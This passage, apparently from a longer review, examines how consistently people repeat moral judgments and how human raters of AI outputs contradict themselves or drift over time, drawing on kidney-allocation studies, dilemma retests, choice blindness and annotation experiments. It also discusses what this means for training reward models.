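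Study Two analysed 52 people, who saw each repeated pair twice per session. Their average stability was at least 99% on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% on the three contested ones. In Study One, which had 19 people, stability was 90% on the only pair that really divided opinion.

People varied widely in how consistent they were. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four scored below 60%, about what random answering would produce.

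### How often two answers disagree

A response stability of 85% does not mean that a retest would contradict the first answer 15% of the time. Two answers disagree if the first is the person's usual one and the second is not, or the other way round. If the answers are independent, the chance of this is

0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

So if one person has a stability of 85%, two of their answers disagree about 25.5% of the time. In a group with the same average stability, the same person's two answers will usually disagree less often. For example, if half the group has a stability of 100% and the other half 70%, the first half never disagree with themselves and the second half do so 42% of the time, which makes 21% overall.

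The table shows both calculations for the contested pairs in Study Two. The adjusted column uses the published spread between people and assumes that everyone saw each pair 20 times. The last two columns give the average time people took to choose their usual patient and to choose the other one.

| Contested pair | Response stability | Two answers disagree (simple) | Two answers disagree (adjusted) | Seconds, usual answer | Seconds, other answer |
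|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 24% | 21% | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Second | 86.4% | 24% | 20% | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Third | 87.9% | 21% | 18% | 9.1 | 12.4 |

### Close calls

People took longer over their unusual answers, so haste probably doesn't explain them. A better explanation is that some choices were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. The model estimates how much weight the person gives to each fact and adds these weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the contested pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (r = 0.43).

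This is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's choices, including the repeated ones. If someone wavers on a pair, the model tends to give the two patients in that pair similar scores. A later study with some of the same researchers fitted the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, and still found that people were less stable on close calls.

A person whose values never change can therefore still give unstable answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone chooses the same patient 95% of the time when the patients' scores differ by 3, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. If the person is indifferent between two patients, changing the answer isn't a mistake. Premise 3 of the durability argument equates what a person values with whatever stays the same, but on a close call, what stays the same may be a slight leaning that a single answer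 reveals poorly.

People contradict themselves on contested pairs, but developers cannot avoid this problem by asking only easy questions. When almost everyone agrees on a pair, the answers show much less about how a particular person weighs waiting time against years of life.

### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with more people and fewer sessions. They analysed data from 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. The patients now differed on up to eight facts, including past crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

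Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. If those departures were independent, two answers to the same pair would disagree 11% to 32% of the time. People were most consistent on the two pairs where nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Those who took more facts into account were less consistent, as were those who took longer to answer, though the link with time was modest.

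These figures are not strictly comparable with those from Study Two. Someone who attended three sessions saw each repeated pair only six times, and a person choosing at random would average a stability of 66% over six presentations. Unstable people therefore look somewhat more stable in the shorter study than they are.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (ρ = −0.12). Random changes in people's states would not produce this pattern, so it is evidence of gradual change. However, the gap between sessions explains only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

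The researchers then split people into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on response stability and on agreement between their session models.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more facts |
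| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many facts, but changed how much weight each one got |

A median split labels about half the people unstable, however consistent they are, so the group sizes do not show how common instability is. The groups do suggest that people change in different ways. Those who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone cannot show which.

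### What instability does to a model's predictions

People who repeat their moral judgments less consistently are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable of four groups than for the most stable. A single language model trained on everyone's choices did worse for all four groups, but its error rates for the least and most stable groups differed by only 5 points.

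Part of the 16-point difference would arise even if nobody's values changed. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer is wrong 20% of the time. An error rate that grows with time is better evidence that the person has changed.

For the least stable group, the error rate did grow significantly in three of four tests, each using a network trained on one session and tested on all later ones. The researchers' regression for networks trained on the first session implies that the error rate in this group rose from about 27% ten choices after training to about 31% after 240 choices, while in the most stable group it rose from about 15% to 17%. Over a week or so, then, the error rate depended less on elapsed time than on how consistent the person was at the start.

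Boerstler and colleagues had compared session models in a similar way. In Study Two, models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the session models contained more random error. Each was trained on only about 60 choices, while each model of a whole person was trained on up to 600. Even an artificial decision-maker that always followed the same rule agreed with itself only 89% of the time.

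Real people scored 80% and the artificial decision-maker scored 89%. From this remaining gap, the researchers concluded that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That may be right, but the artificial decision-maker never wavered on a close call. A person with fixed values who sometimes did would also score below 89%.

### How much of the instability belongs to the session?

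The studies so far leave open whether people change their answers from day to day or from minute to minute. Suppose three raters each have a response stability of 85% on the same pair:

- The first has an 85% chance of giving the usual answer every time, whatever the day. Two answers disagree 25.5% of the time, whether they come from the same session or different ones.
- The second gives the usual answer throughout 85% of sessions and the opposite answer throughout the rest. Two answers from the same session never disagree, while two from different sessions disagree 25.5% of the time.
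- The third gives the usual answer 95% of the time when rested and 75% when tired, and half the sessions are of each kind. Two answers from the same session disagree 23.5% of the time, and two from different sessions 25.5%.

The difference between the same-session and different-session rates of disagreement is twice the variance, across sessions, of the rater's chance of giving the usual answer. For the third rater, this chance is always 10 percentage points above or below its average, so the difference is 2 × 0.1², or 2 percentage points. Tiredness has a large effect on this rater's choices but produces only this small difference, so finding a small difference would not prove that a rater's state is unimportant.

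Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish response noise, which affects an answer after the person has weighed the options, from preference noise, which affects the weights themselves. If a rater's weights shift for a whole session, many answers that day should move in the same direction, for example toward patients who have waited longest. Noise that affects each answer separately would not produce this pattern.

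Study Two and the 2025 study both repeated pairs within and between sessions, but neither paper reports same-session and between-session agreement separately. The researchers could calculate both rates from the data they already have. The 404 people in the 2025 study gave nearly 10,000 pairs of same-session answers, enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between the rates. Study Two has only about 1,400 such pairs for its contested cases, probably too few to detect a difference that small. Some people may have recognised the repeated pairs, which would inflate same-session agreement.

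### Sacrificing one person to save five

People also change their answers about more familiar moral problems. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. In one, an agent could push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. People rated from 1 to 7 whether the agent should act, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later.

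On average, 14% of people changed sides on a dilemma, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. About another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Those who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, about half the scale, so most took more than a small step across the midpoint. More than half the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma, but few did so on three or more.

The 8–20% here is the rate at which two answers disagree. The 6–20% in the 2025 kidney study measures something different, so the dilemma figure should be compared with the converted kidney figures of 11–32%. On that comparison, participants reversed their judgments somewhat less often on the dilemmas, perhaps because many had firm views about killing, or because the scale had a midpoint for people who could not decide.

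Changing a moral judgment for a good reason isn't a flaw, so the researchers checked whether good reasons explained the changes. They brought 241 people back for a third round after another week. A judgment changed by a convincing argument should usually last. But the odds of changing sides in the third round were about five times as high for people who had changed sides between the first two rounds as for those who hadn't. About 16% of people said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and they accounted for only 19% of the changes of side. People don't always know why their judgments change, so these self-reports are weak evidence, but both results suggest that most of the changes had little to do with reasons.

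### Retests of moral questionnaires

Psychologists also measure moral views with questionnaires of general statements, such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving". Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, collected retest results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire from earlier studies by Graham, Curry, Hatemi and their colleagues. Each range in the table spans the results for the six dilemmas or for the areas of morality that a questionnaire covers.

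| Judgments | People | Time between tests | Retest correlation | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 | 8–20% |
| Moral Foundations (Curry) | 137 | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 | – |
| Moral Foundations (Graham) | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | – |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |
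| Morality-as-Cooperation (Curry) | 137 | 30 days | 0.66–0.87 | – |

People contradicted themselves about as often after a week as after two and a half years. If their moral views were steadily changing, they should have contradicted themselves far more often after the longer gap. Random error and temporary states explain the pattern better, because both have their full effect by the next session. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions differed. The one-year retest was the second retest for the same people, and practice may make answers more consistent. In the dilemma study, the average correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two.

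Correlations can also mislead when people differ little from one another, which is the reason behind the "reliability paradox". Of the six dilemmas, the one about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for their organs had the lowest rate of changes of side, 8%, but also the second-lowest correlation, 0.61. Most people probably gave similar answers, so a few large changes were enough to alter how people ranked relative to one another.

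In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes were more stable over time when people saw them as more strongly based on morality. This remained true after accounting for people's certainty and how important they considered the topic, although the size of the effect varied by topic. Ratings of a chatbot's tone may therefore be less stable than ratings of whether it should help someone commit a crime.

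### Moods, smells and clean hands

If moral judgments depended heavily on mood, ordinary changes in mood might explain why people contradict themselves. Some well-known experiments appeared to show that mood affects moral judgments. In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people who watched a short comedy clip before the footbridge dilemma were more willing to push the man than people who watched a neutral clip. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a disgusting smell made moral judgments harsher.

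Later results were less consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list studies for and against effects of tiredness, alcohol and bad smells on moral judgment. They did not record their own participants' moods, so they could not test whether mood explained the changes in judgment.

Research on cleanliness produced one of the clearest failures to replicate. In another 2008 paper, Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged wrongdoing less severely after unscrambling sentences about cleanliness (d = 0.60) or washing their hands (d = 0.85). Each experiment had only about 40 participants. In 2014, David Johnson and colleagues repeated both experiments with the original materials and more participants (208 and 126), and found effects within 0.01 of zero.

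In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, and found an average effect of 0.11. The effect disappeared when they corrected for the likelihood that unsuccessful studies were missing. In 2020, 11 laboratories repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had made judgments harsher. They tested more than 1,100 participants and did not find the effect.

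Even an effect of 0.11 would shift a 50–50 split only to about 54–46, so everyday disgust is unlikely to explain why 14% of people change sides in a week. Severe exhaustion or distress might matter more, and some moods may affect only certain dilemmas.

These findings weaken the durability argument in a different way from the evidence on lasting interventions. If cleanliness and disgust barely change moral judgments, premise 1 fails for them, and there is little effect to wear off. They still seem to fit premise 2 well, since the influence of a passing mood or an incidental prime should fade quickly. Reworded questions are a separate matter, because the wording is part of what a person is judging.

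### Hypothetical patients and missing participants

The kidney decisions in these studies did not affect real patients, and people may take more care when their decisions do. *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, a chapter for a handbook of ethics and social psychology, describes the evidence that judgments about moral dilemmas predict real behaviour as "rather mixed and inconclusive". In one experiment it cites, by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, people decided whether to give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

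This matters less for AI raters than for doctors, because comparing two replies on a screen is the raters' actual job. A bigger difference is that the kidney studies listed every relevant fact in a few short rows. A rater who compares two long replies may notice an error on Monday and miss it on Thursday, which would make their ratings less stable even if their values hadn't changed.

Many people also dropped out. In the 2025 study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. In Study Two, 52 of the 82 people recruited answered enough questions to be included. If people who keep coming back are more careful, the published figures understate how often people in general contradict themselves. Professional raters have to pass quality checks and come back to be paid, so they may be more like the people who stayed.

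### Steady averages, changeable people

A group's answers can look the same from week to week while many of its members change theirs. If 10 of 100 people switch from Patient A to Patient B and another 10 switch from B to A, the totals stay the same even though a fifth of the group changed their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that research on question wording has a similar problem. They argue that experiments that give different wordings to different people cannot accurately show how much wording changes moral judgments, so they gave the same people both wordings.

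This is a problem for premise 3 of the durability argument. If a rating expresses a person's values only when the person would repeat it later, about a fifth of ordinary answers to contested questions don't express the person's values, even though nobody intervened. A defender of the argument can reply that ordinary changes go in both directions and largely cancel out in a big group, whereas an intervention pushes many raters the same way.

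The reply has some force, so researchers need to look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose raters judge 100 contested pairs, each with one padded response and one short one, and judge them again a week later. One group gets a reminder about padding before the first session only, and a control group gets none. On average, raters in the treated group change 26 judgments and those in the control group change 20. About 20 of the treated group's changes would probably have happened without the reminder, but researchers who saw only that group might attribute all 26 to the reminder wearing off. If the control group's changes are split evenly between the two directions, while the treated group makes 16 toward the padded response and 10 away from it, the fading reminder has shifted the treated group's judgments toward the padded responses by a net six out of 100.

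## Inconsistency and drift in raters' work

Raters who judge AI outputs contradict themselves too. In two datasets, the same person sometimes gave very different scores to similar or even identical material. Some raters also drifted, changing their standards over weeks of work. Scattered contradictions mostly add noise to the data, but drift shifts many ratings in the same direction, as an intervention does. Drift can therefore make a useless reminder look effective or a lasting lesson appear to have faded.

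### Opinions made up for the question

Political scientists encountered inconsistent answers long before AI developers did. Between 1956 and 1960, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times about policy. Philip Converse analysed the interviews in 1964 and found that on some questions many people's answers changed almost at random. He called these answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no underlying view. Ghafouri and colleagues, summarising later research, note that people answer such questions anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

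Converse tested the idea with a simple model in which some people have a firm opinion and always repeat it, while everyone else answers at random, with even odds for each side. If 40% have a firm opinion, 70% of people will give the same answer in two interviews (the 40%, plus half of the remaining 60%), whether the interviews are two or four years apart. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews will also answer at random in the third. The answers to one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, fitted the model closely.

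Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent. Someone who mildly favours public housing might agree with a loosely worded statement one year and disagree the next, because neither answer quite fits. The same could happen to a rater asked whether a reply is "appropriate".

A constructed preference is one that people form when asked, from whatever considerations are salient. Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this in 1995. In a 1971 experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but set a higher selling price on the other, probably because naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Both answers reflect something the person cares about, and the person might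 give both again next week.

This difference matters for premise 3 of the durability argument, which assumes that an intervention covers up a settled view. A rater with a non-attitude has no such view. A rater who constructs a preference cares about several things, and a reminder to check sources may make their ratings more repeatable by determining which of them comes to mind. But consistent ratings after a reminder don't prove that the rater cares about sources, because someone with no view has no reason to resist the reminder and might follow it every time.

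### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

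Neither figure shows how often people contradict themselves on the same item. In PRISM, only the prompts had to be similar, and the two replies differed in 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. A rater who scores a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is doing the job properly. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs of prompts deserved different ratings. For instance, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked about pupils' personal details more generally. People reasonably rated the broader request more harmful, by 23 points on average.

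The other three pairs in PluriHarms are a fairer test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. The same person's ratings for these pairs were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The group's average ratings for the two versions also differed, at 80 and 65. Random answers would not produce a shift like that, so one version probably just sounded more alarming.

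The results also depend on the threshold and on which pairs the researchers include. When they applied the same similarity cut-off to 43,933 PRISM pairs rather than the original 683, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 19.9% to 54.9%. The 19.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the original pairs' average gap of 23.7 points. Even if all the consistent pairs had differed by nearly 15 points, the inconsistent ones would have had to differ by about 59 on average. In another check, which included less similar prompts, the share of inconsistent PRISM pairs fell from 54% to 21% when the researchers replaced the 15-point threshold with twice the standard deviation of each rater's score differences.

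The researchers narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or carelessness, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

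All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they cannot be used to estimate how often raters repeat a score. The researchers also relied on their own reading of the content to classify the cases. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. But the scores may have depended on the other replies shown. People in PRISM saw several models' replies to their opening message together, so a plain greeting might have earned 100 next to a clumsy one and 50 next to a warmer one.

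### What a filter for inconsistency removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful then changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is limited evidence that unstable ratings distort the data, because the researchers measured inconsistency differently here, without any repeated items. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts.

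This measure penalises people who make distinctions within a theme. Someone who rates five privacy requests at 5, 10, 50, 90 and 95 looks inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings next month.

The filter also removed mostly lenient raters. People with below-average inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the others did. This may be partly because the scale gives strict raters less room to vary. Ratings that average 90 cannot have a standard deviation above 30, while ratings that average 50 can have one as high as 50. The changed verdicts show that strict and lenient raters disagree about many prompts, but not that the strict ones have more stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

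In the study, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural differences explained little or none of the variation in this measure, so developers probably cannot solve the problem by hiring different people.

### Raters who accept a choice they never made

In the choice blindness experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply under a heading that labeled it as their choice. 91% of the 200 swaps went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

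An explanation that a rater writes afterwards is therefore poor evidence of why they chose a reply. But the experiment did not test whether people would make the same choice again. Someone could overlook the swap and still pick their original reply a week later. The page made swaps hard to spot because it showed only one reply, without saying whether that was A or B. Many of the comparisons may also have been close, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

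People probably missed fewer than 91% of the swaps, because some noticed more than they reported. Nine participants objected to no swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Other explanations matched the reply the person had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered it.

False feedback about a choice may have a lasting effect. Wu cites earlier choice blindness experiments in which misreporting people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Wu could have tested whether raters respond the same way by bringing participants back a week later and comparing their new choices on swapped and unswapped pairs.

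### How a rater's standards move

Several processes can change how a rater applies the same criteria over time. They often occur together but have different signs.

| Process | What happens | Effect of a few days' rest | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The rater gets better at applying the criteria | Most of the change remains | Answers move closer to those of experts |
| Fatigue | The rater pays less attention | Most of the change disappears | The rater contradicts their earlier answers more often |
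| Shifting standard | The rater moves the line between one label and the next | The change may remain | The same items get higher or lower scores than before |
| Step between batches | Something changes between two periods of work | Depends on the cause | Scores jump between batches but stay level within each one |

A rater's standard can shift when the mix of items changes. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some purple dots blue. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. As an AI improves and harmful replies become rarer, raters may start to mark milder replies as harmful without realising it.

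### Getting better, or getting used to the task?

The clearest sign of learning comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). Its 25 raters, who included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, read dialogues in which somebody tried to influence a teenager. They identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person was using. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again from scratch in the fourth week.

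The raters used almost the same number of technique labels both times, 1,821 and then 1,816, but they changed many of the labels. On average, they kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. They kept 74.5% for flattery but only 40.8% for "liking", a vaguer category that they often replaced with a more specific one.

The raters became faster, going from 6.6 minutes per dialogue at the start to 5.9, and felt more certain of their answers. Experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than the other raters did. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but hardly changed among the others. To test the quality of the labels, the researchers used them to teach language models the same task. A model given 30 of the later examples scored 0.536 for overlap with the correct labels, compared with 0.521 for a model given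 the earlier versions.

This small improvement fits learning, but it could also come from how the test was made. Its "correct" labels came from the same raters' work in the second and third weeks. After the first week, the researchers had held a session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. The later labels could match the test better just because the raters made both sets after that session, when they were also more used to the categories. No group skipped the session, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of practice. The raters also found the work more demanding at the end, so some may have been learning and tiring at the same time.

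### Tired students and busy weeks

Raters can also become less reliable over a long task. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. Agreement between them fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches, as the students approached end-of-term deadlines and tests.

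The students also got faster, with the typical time between labels falling from about 20 seconds during training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. But most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high, and the students were no faster on tweets they disagreed about. In the experiment on influence techniques, raters sped up while showing signs of improvement, so a developer cannot tell from speed alone whether raters are learning or getting careless.

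The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 tweets, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that students were working on autopilot. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rater who started to use one label more often would also produce longer runs, even while reading every tweet attentively. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a careful rater who labelled such tweets in random order would produce an average run of 1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²), or about 1.6.

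The researchers found that timing predicted agreement best. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. They suggest that students who worked at the same time shared a context and similar energy levels. But people who rate a tweet at the same moment can be in different moods. Students who worked at the same time may also have talked to each other, and they worked this way mostly in the early batches, when agreement was high anyway. The study measured agreement between students and did not ask anyone to label a tweet twice, so it cannot show whose standards changed.

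### A jump between two batches

Hidden repeats directly measure changes in one person's ratings. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used them in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers that contained the phrase and marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early sentences reappeared later under new identifiers. One rater gave the same label both times to 61 of these 80 sentences, and the other did so for 67.

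The rater who kept 67 labels looked more consistent, but was also the one whose standard seemed to jump between batches. This person found 5.6% of uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch (about 14 of 252) and 10.0% in the second (40 of 400), with no clear trend within either batch. The hidden repeats could not reveal the jump because both ratings of a repeated item came from the same batch. The jump might also be chance, since a difference this large would arise by luck about one time in 20.

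If the change was real, the researchers' analysis of the first batch is a more likely cause than the mix of items. They did it before labelling the second batch, so they had already spent time thinking about what made the phrase annoying. The mix probably did not cause the change because the second batch contained a larger share of recent papers, where annoying uses were more common, and in Levari's experiments people applied a label less readily when the thing it described became more common. The rater who kept 61 labels had a steady rate across both batches but reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and in a later set marked more uses in recent papers as annoying.

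### How much depends on the task

Raters may become less consistent with themselves as the gap between ratings grows. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hate speech labels by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, which found that raters' agreement with their own earlier labels declined over time. In 2025 Abercrombie and colleagues argued that researchers should measure this self-agreement to distinguish real differences of opinion from careless or unstable labelling.

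The task can affect a rater's consistency more than the time between ratings does. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode with a function, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The expert had designed the labels and did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The episodes usually began in similar places, but their labels often changed. In one myth, the expert frequently started the same function one step earlier or later than before. A rater of chatbot replies might notice the same flaw on two occasions but call it unhelpful the first time and harmful the second.

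*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) reports nearly perfect consistency. Over several rounds, Pizzorno corrected a computer's grammatical analysis of household inventories from medieval Marseille. Some word sequences reappeared weeks or months later, so Pizzorno could compare 286 pairs of decisions. Pizzorno treats the agreement as an upper limit because repeated formulas are the easiest case. Starting from the computer's suggestions may also have made the decisions more alike.

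The table compares these results. Kappa and alpha measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they are not comparable with percentages.

| Task | Raters | Time between ratings | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a phrase is annoying | 2 | Within one batch | 76% and 84% |
| Identifying techniques of influence | 25 | 2–4 weeks | Alpha 0.44 |
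| Naming the function of an episode | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 |
| Deciding where an episode begins | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.47–0.73 |
| Correcting the grammar of repeated phrases | 1 | Weeks or months | 99–100% |

Checking whether a chatbot got a date right is probably more like correcting grammar, while judging whether its tone is condescending is more like deciding whether a phrase is annoying. Developers should therefore measure how consistent raters normally are on their own task before concluding that an intervention has made them inconsistent.

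### Detecting drift

Hidden repeats can detect drift if some of them span different batches. A developer also needs repeats with short gaps, to measure how often a rater changes an answer when there has been little time to drift. If the rater changes more answers after a month than within an hour, the extra changes could come from drift or from the rater's state that day. Drift is the better explanation if most of them are in the same direction, month after month.

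Repeated items from a single rater can reveal only large shifts. If 16 of 80 labels change, at least 13 must change in the same direction for the shift to be significant on a standard test, which is a net shift of 10 labels, or 12.5 percentage points. The rise from 5.6% to 10.0% was much smaller, so 80 repeats would probably have missed it even if they had spanned both batches. Combining repeats from many raters makes a shared shift easier to detect, but it can hide individual changes if some raters become stricter and others more lenient.

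Fixed reference items, which every rater judges again in each batch, mixed in with new ones, are better for tracking a whole group. If the average score for new replies falls from 70 to 66, the AI may have got worse or the raters may have become stricter. But if the average for 30 reference replies falls by the same amount, the raters must have changed, because those replies are the same as before. The developer can also tell whether the raters have become more accurate if experts have agreed on the right scores for the reference replies.

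Raters may start to recognise reference items and repeat their earlier scores, which would hide drift. Developers can reduce this risk by alternating between several matched sets of items. They can also ask newly hired raters to judge a shuffled mix of replies from, say, March and June. If the new raters score both months' replies equally but the original raters scored June's lower, the original raters have probably drifted.

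Shuffling the items that raters judge can limit the effect of drift even when nobody measures it. Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed sentences from older and newer papers together, so a change in a rater's standard affected both kinds about equally. A developer who compares two AI models should shuffle their replies in the same way. If raters judge one model in March and the other in April, any drift will look like a difference between the models.

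### When drift looks like an intervention

A reminder or lesson often comes at the start of a batch, when ratings are likely to shift suddenly for other reasons. One of the two readers who rated uses of "rather than" was annoyed almost twice as often in the second batch, without any reminder. If the readers had been given one before that batch, it might have seemed to cause the increase.

Gradual drift can also distort estimates of how long an effect lasts. Suppose raters get a lesson on padding at the start of the fourth week of a six-week contract. The table shows their average score for padded replies in two imaginary cases. In the first, raters become stricter by a point a week, and the lesson lowers scores by 6 points at first, then 4, then 2. In the second, raters become more lenient by a point a week, and the lesson lowers scores by 6 points for the rest of the contract.

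| Week | Stricter, no lesson | Stricter, fading lesson | More lenient, no lesson | More lenient, lasting lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 69 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 | 68 | 68 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 67 | 61 | 73 | 67 |
| 5 | 66 | 62 | 74 | 68 |
| 6 | 65 | 63 | 75 | 69 |

A researcher who had scores only from the raters who took the lesson would compare each later week with the average of the first three. In the stricter group that average is 69, so the lesson seems to lower scores by 8 points in week 4 and by 6 in week 6. Three quarters of the effect appears to remain, when only a third does. In the more lenient group the average is 71, and the apparent effect halves, from 4 points to 2, although the actual effect hasn't faded at all.

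An untreated group working in the same weeks solves this problem. Reference items alone are not enough, because the lesson changes the scores for those too. A developer who wants every rater to have the lesson can randomly choose the week in which each person gets it, then compare raters who have had it with those still waiting. This comparison is no longer possible once everyone has had the lesson, so a developer who wants to know whether the effect lasts for a month has to keep some raters waiting at least that long.

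## What a reward model keeps of a rater's passing state

A rater may forget a reminder about padding by lunchtime, but the developer still trains the reward model on that morning's labels, so the reminder's effect can last in the model after it has faded in the rater. Premise 4 of the durability argument is that a model trained on labels influenced by a passing state will generalise badly. That depends mainly on whether the state pushes many labels in the same direction and whether the developer wants them pushed that way.

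### From a state to a model's replies

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow a rater's passing state through training in four steps. They study the strain of working with distressing material, but the same arithmetic applies to a deliberate intervention.

They first let the scores depend on the rater's state, s. A rater in that state prefers reply A to reply B with probability

P(A preferred to B | s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

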